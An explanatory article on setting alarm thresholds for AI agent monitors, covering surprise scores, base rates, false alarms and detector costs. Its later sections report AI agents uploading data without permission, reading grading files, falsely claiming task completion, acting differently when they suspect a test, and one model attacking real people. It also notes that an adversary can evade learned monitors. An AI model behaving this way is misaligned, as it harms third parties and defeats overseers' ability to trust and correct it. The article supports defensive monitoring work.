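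An engineer can also run a learned and a written monitor together. Hofmeyr and colleagues worked out the effect of adding layers of detection that err independently. If each of two such monitors misses 10% of harmful runs, together they miss only 1%, but if each flags 3% of harmless runs, together they flag almost 6%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because two monitors that read the same log both miss anything it doesn't record.

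## Setting the alarm and judging the monitor

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. Whether the monitor is useful depends on how common bad runs are, and one that barely works can have impressive published results. The automata that Cho and colleagues built from agent traces are a good example, because the paper gives enough figures to work out how well its monitor works.

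### Measuring surprise

Each automaton has one state per activity plus a starting state, and its arrows show which activity can follow which. As a last step, the method deletes every arrow that occurs only once across all the traces, unless it is the only arrow leaving its state.

The simplest way to use an automaton as a monitor is to replay a new run through it and count the steps that have a matching arrow. New runs fitted almost perfectly on every dataset, but the fit predicted failure no better than chance. The team had built the automata from both failed and successful runs, so the permitted paths already included the usual ways of failing. In the customer-service tasks, even separate automata for successes and failures had the same structure, and successful and failed runs differed only in how often the agent took each path.

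A surprise score uses these frequencies. Let C(q, a) be the number of times activity *a* followed state *q* in the training traces, C(q) the number of times any activity did, and |A| the number of different activities. The estimated probability of *a* is then

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + |A|)

The added 1 gives a small probability even to an activity that never followed *q*. The surprise is −log₂ P(a | q), measured in bits. Suppose a coding agent has 24 activities, and its training traces contain 1,000 steps that came straight after an edit:

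| Next activity | Times it followed an edit | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 511 | 512/1,024 | 1 bit |
| Open another file | 3 | 4/1,024 | 8 bits |
| Submit the work | 0 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

The average surprise over all the steps of a run measures how unusual the run is as a whole.

### How well surprise predicts failure

Cho and colleagues described each run with five such figures, including its average surprise, its largest surprise and the change from the first half to the second. They added details about each state, such as how often the agent visited it and how often errors occurred there. They then used runs with known outcomes to train a classifier, made up of 200 small decision trees, to separate failures from successes.

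AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On new runs, AUROC ranged from 0.70 for a set of synthetic coding traces to 0.94 for customer service at a telecom company. It was 0.80 for SWE-agent, a system in which a language model tries to fix bugs in real software.

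These are good results, but a model with 200 trees is not a short rule list, and the automaton accounts for only part of the performance. In a comparison on SWE-agent using a simpler classifier, features from the automaton's states reached 0.813, while six basic statistics about the sequence of activities, such as its length, reached 0.782.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the choice of alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

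### A two-rule monitor

Cho and colleagues also tested a monitor that is simple enough to read. One rule checks whether the cycle rate, a measure of how much the agent loops, is above 0.778. The other sets a minimum number of distinct states. The monitor starts after a short warm-up and also reacts when the agent stays in one state for five steps in a row.

Three measures describe its performance:

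- precision, the share of flagged runs that really fail;
- recall, the share of failing runs that the monitor flags;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

On SWE-agent, the monitor had a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904. On average, the alarm came when the run was only 32% complete. However, 84.3% of the runs failed, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run would give a slightly better F1 of 0.914.

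The test set had 400 runs, and the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Runs that failed | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 322 | 53 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 10 |

The false-alarm rate is therefore 53/63, or 84%. The monitor flags nearly all the failures because it flags nearly everything.

F1 scores are also hard to compare across tasks with different base rates. On airline customer service, the same kind of monitor had an F1 of only 0.776, but it separated failures from successes much better than on SWE-agent, catching 79% of failures and flagging about 37% of successes. On the synthetic coding traces, where few runs failed, it flagged every run.

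### The same monitor when failures are rare

Suppose a company uses this monitor on an agent that fails in 5% of its runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 fail and 950 succeed. At the same rates, the monitor flags about 48 of the failures and 799 of the successes. Its precision is 48/847, or about 6%, while a run picked at random has a 5% chance of being a failure. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

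precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This calculation assumes that *r* and *f* stay the same when the base rate changes. They may not, because a more reliable agent may also fail in different ways.

Cho and colleagues also report results for rules that use only the cycle rate, with stricter and stricter thresholds. The false-alarm rates and the last column below follow from their figures:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Precision in the study | Precision if 5% fail |
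|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-rule monitor | 95.5% | 84% | 85.9% | 6% |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 85.2% | 71% | 86.4% | 6% |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 65.3% | 37% | 90.5% | 9% |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 38.9% | 10% | 95.6% | 18% |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 11.3% | 0% | 100% | 11% to 100% |

The strictest rule raised no false alarms, but the test set had only 63 successful runs. A rule that flags 4.6% of successful runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 63. If the strictest rule had that false alarm rate and 5% of runs failed, its precision would be only 11%.

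The strictest rule also misses most failures, partly because there are two kinds of failing runs. In 44% of them, the agent got stuck in a loop of edits and the run lasted 99 steps. In the other 56%, it stopped after about 29 steps, usually by submitting a fix that didn't work. These short runs had a lower cycle rate, so a rule that looks for loops will miss many of them.

Serious harm is usually much rarer than 5%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

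That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first scan looked for internet access rather than harm, so most of its flags were correct, but there were too many for people to read. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents because it missed some transcripts with internet access, and changing the alarm threshold can't catch incidents in runs that never reach the monitor.

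### What learned detectors add and cost

A trained language model can use the content of a run as well as its sequence of events. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters to detect anomalous traces and identify the first wrong step. They ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. Fine-tuning raised precision from 79.1% to 82.9% and recall from 69.0% to 82.5%. The improvement was much larger for finding the wrong step and describing the error, from 6% to 54%.

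Half of the test traces were anomalous, and the team made these by inserting a fault into a good trace and having a language model continue from there. If the published precision and recall refer to the anomalous traces, the detector flagged about 17% of the normal ones. At that rate, its precision would be about 20% if only 5% of traces were anomalous. That is higher than the two-rule monitor's precision at the same base rate, but artificial faults may be easier to detect than real ones.

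Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a fuller account of costs. Their monitor uses five small language models that read a coding agent's last three actions and their results, then estimate the probability that the run will fail. If the average estimate is too high, the monitor stops the run to save money. The team compared it with large language models acting as judges, on 425 bug-fixing tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified:

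| Monitor | Agent | Failures caught | Successes stopped | Cost of monitoring | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 1.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 8.2% | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| StopLoss | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 4.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |

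Claude Opus 5 was the best detector in the study, with an AUROC of 0.75, but using it cost more than it saved. StopLoss saved money with one agent by stopping very few runs, and stopped none with the other. For comparison, replaying a trace through one of Cho and colleagues' automata takes 0.006 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so its cost is negligible.

Whether a monitor is too expensive depends on its purpose. Claude Opus 5 cost about 30 cents per run, which is too much if the goal is to save computing time but very little if it is to prevent the loss of a customer database.

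### Weighing missed failures against false alarms

A threshold is a good one if it keeps the total cost of mistakes low. Suppose again that 5% of 1,000 runs fail, and that an alarm always comes early enough to prevent the damage. If a false alarm costs one unit, such as ten minutes of an engineer's time, the total cost of missed failures and false alarms depends on how many units a missed failure costs:

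| Alarm rule | Missed failure costs 10 | Missed failure costs 40 | Missed failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | **396** | 1,313 | 3,147 |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 520 | 1,041 | 2,083 |
| Two-rule monitor | 821 | **888** | 1,022 |
| Flag every run | 950 | 950 | **950** |

The two-rule monitor is the cheapest choice only when a missed failure costs roughly 30 to 68 times as much as a false alarm. At 40 times, it is only 7% cheaper than checking every run. At 100 times, checking every run is cheaper, so the company doesn't need the monitor.

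### A procedure for setting the alarm

1. Estimate the base rate. Check a random sample of real runs by hand, including runs that the monitor did not flag. If 300 runs contain no bad one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

2. Compare the monitor with trivial ones, such as flagging every run, none, a random selection or just the longest. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a learned monitor with a target of stopping 5% of successful runs saved 20.4% of one agent's tokens, but a rule that looked only at duration saved 11.4%. Task difficulty is another useful baseline. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) warns that early signs of failure may only show that a task is hard, which a filter could detect before the run begins. Its learned stopping rule beat random restarts by at most 1.98 percentage points. All of that gain came from choosing which tasks to restart, and none from telling good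 attempts at a task from bad ones.

3. Choose the threshold from the costs of missed failures and false alarms, as in the table above. Use runs that played no part in fitting the rules, and keep other runs for the final test.

4. Test the chosen threshold on later runs without changing it. Cho and colleagues divided their traces at random, so their results do not show how well the rules work after conditions change. Liang and colleagues set their threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped 1% on SWE-bench Verified but 28% on SWE-bench Pro, a different set of tasks. A rule can even point the wrong way in a new setting. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the successful runs looped more.

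5. Decide who answers an alarm and what they may do. At 1,000 runs a day with 5% failures, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 48 false alarms. At ten minutes each, they take up one person's entire working day. Cho and colleagues recommend the strictest threshold for automatic resets and a cycle rate above 0.750 for alerting a person. The second recommendation is hard to defend for a reliable agent, because that threshold flags 71% of successful runs.

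When reviewers' time is the main limit, the best monitor is the one that finds the most problems within that time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared monitors this way on runs in which an agent claimed to have finished a task it had failed. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best language-model judge. The classifiers were also about 3,300 times faster.

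### Harm that looks normal

A harmful run can consist entirely of ordinary steps. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a web address to cite. Reading a file, uploading text and citing a page are all common, so an automaton that records only which activity follows which could easily accept the run.

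Missing steps are also hard to detect. When Cho and colleagues removed one step from telecom traces, the automaton still accepted 39% of the altered traces. So the monitor might raise no alarm if an agent skipped a check of the customer's identity. A capable adversary who knows the learned pattern can also stay within it.

A monitor also accepts any fault that is common in its normal data. Keeping only runs that passed their tests does not remove such faults. Bühler and colleagues ran coding agents three times on each of 77 tasks and recorded their system calls, which show what an agent's scripts do even when those actions are missing from its own log. Among the tasks on which all three runs passed, the agent read the grading files in 7% of cases and did something unrelated to the task in 18%.

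Fixed rules about system calls avoid this problem for acts that someone has thought to forbid. Bühler and colleagues' rules detected four of five kinds of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%.

Behaviour can also change when a company updates the language model behind its agent. Cho and colleagues' traces from four models doing the same customer-service tasks give an idea of the effect. When they trained and tested a failure predictor on the same model, its AUROC averaged 0.88. The average fell to 0.79 when they tested it on a different model, and the worst pair reached only 0.54. The automata still accepted 96–99% of the steps across models, so counting unfamiliar steps would have given little warning that the predictor had become less reliable.

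Regular retraining helps with such updates but can hide slow change. If an agent skips a safety check in 1% of runs one month, 2% the next and 3% the month after, each month looks much like the one before. A monitor that is always retrained on the latest runs will gradually classify the omission as normal. An engineer can guard against this by keeping the original traces and comparing new runs with them too.

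### Agents that suspect a test

Developers often collect traces in tests before they release an agent. Rules learned from those traces describe how the agent behaves in tests, and it may behave differently in real work if it can tell the two apart. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

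An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a monitor only if it changes what the agent does. Anthropic looked for this in its own behavioural tests by examining the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

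An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, so that its test traces contain few examples of its real faults. It may also be more reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt. During a security test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in tests seriously even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

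If an agent is careful in tests but takes shortcuts in real work, a monitor trained on the test traces will raise false alarms. Reckless behaviour in tests is more dangerous, because the monitor may learn to accept it. The safest remedy is to fit the rules and set the threshold on traces from real work, after people have checked a sample of them for faults. When only test traces are available, an engineer can set a provisional threshold, then compare how often each event occurs in the tests and in the first weeks of use. If the agent verified its changes in 95% of test runs but only 70% of real ones, the test traces are a poor guide to its normal behaviour.
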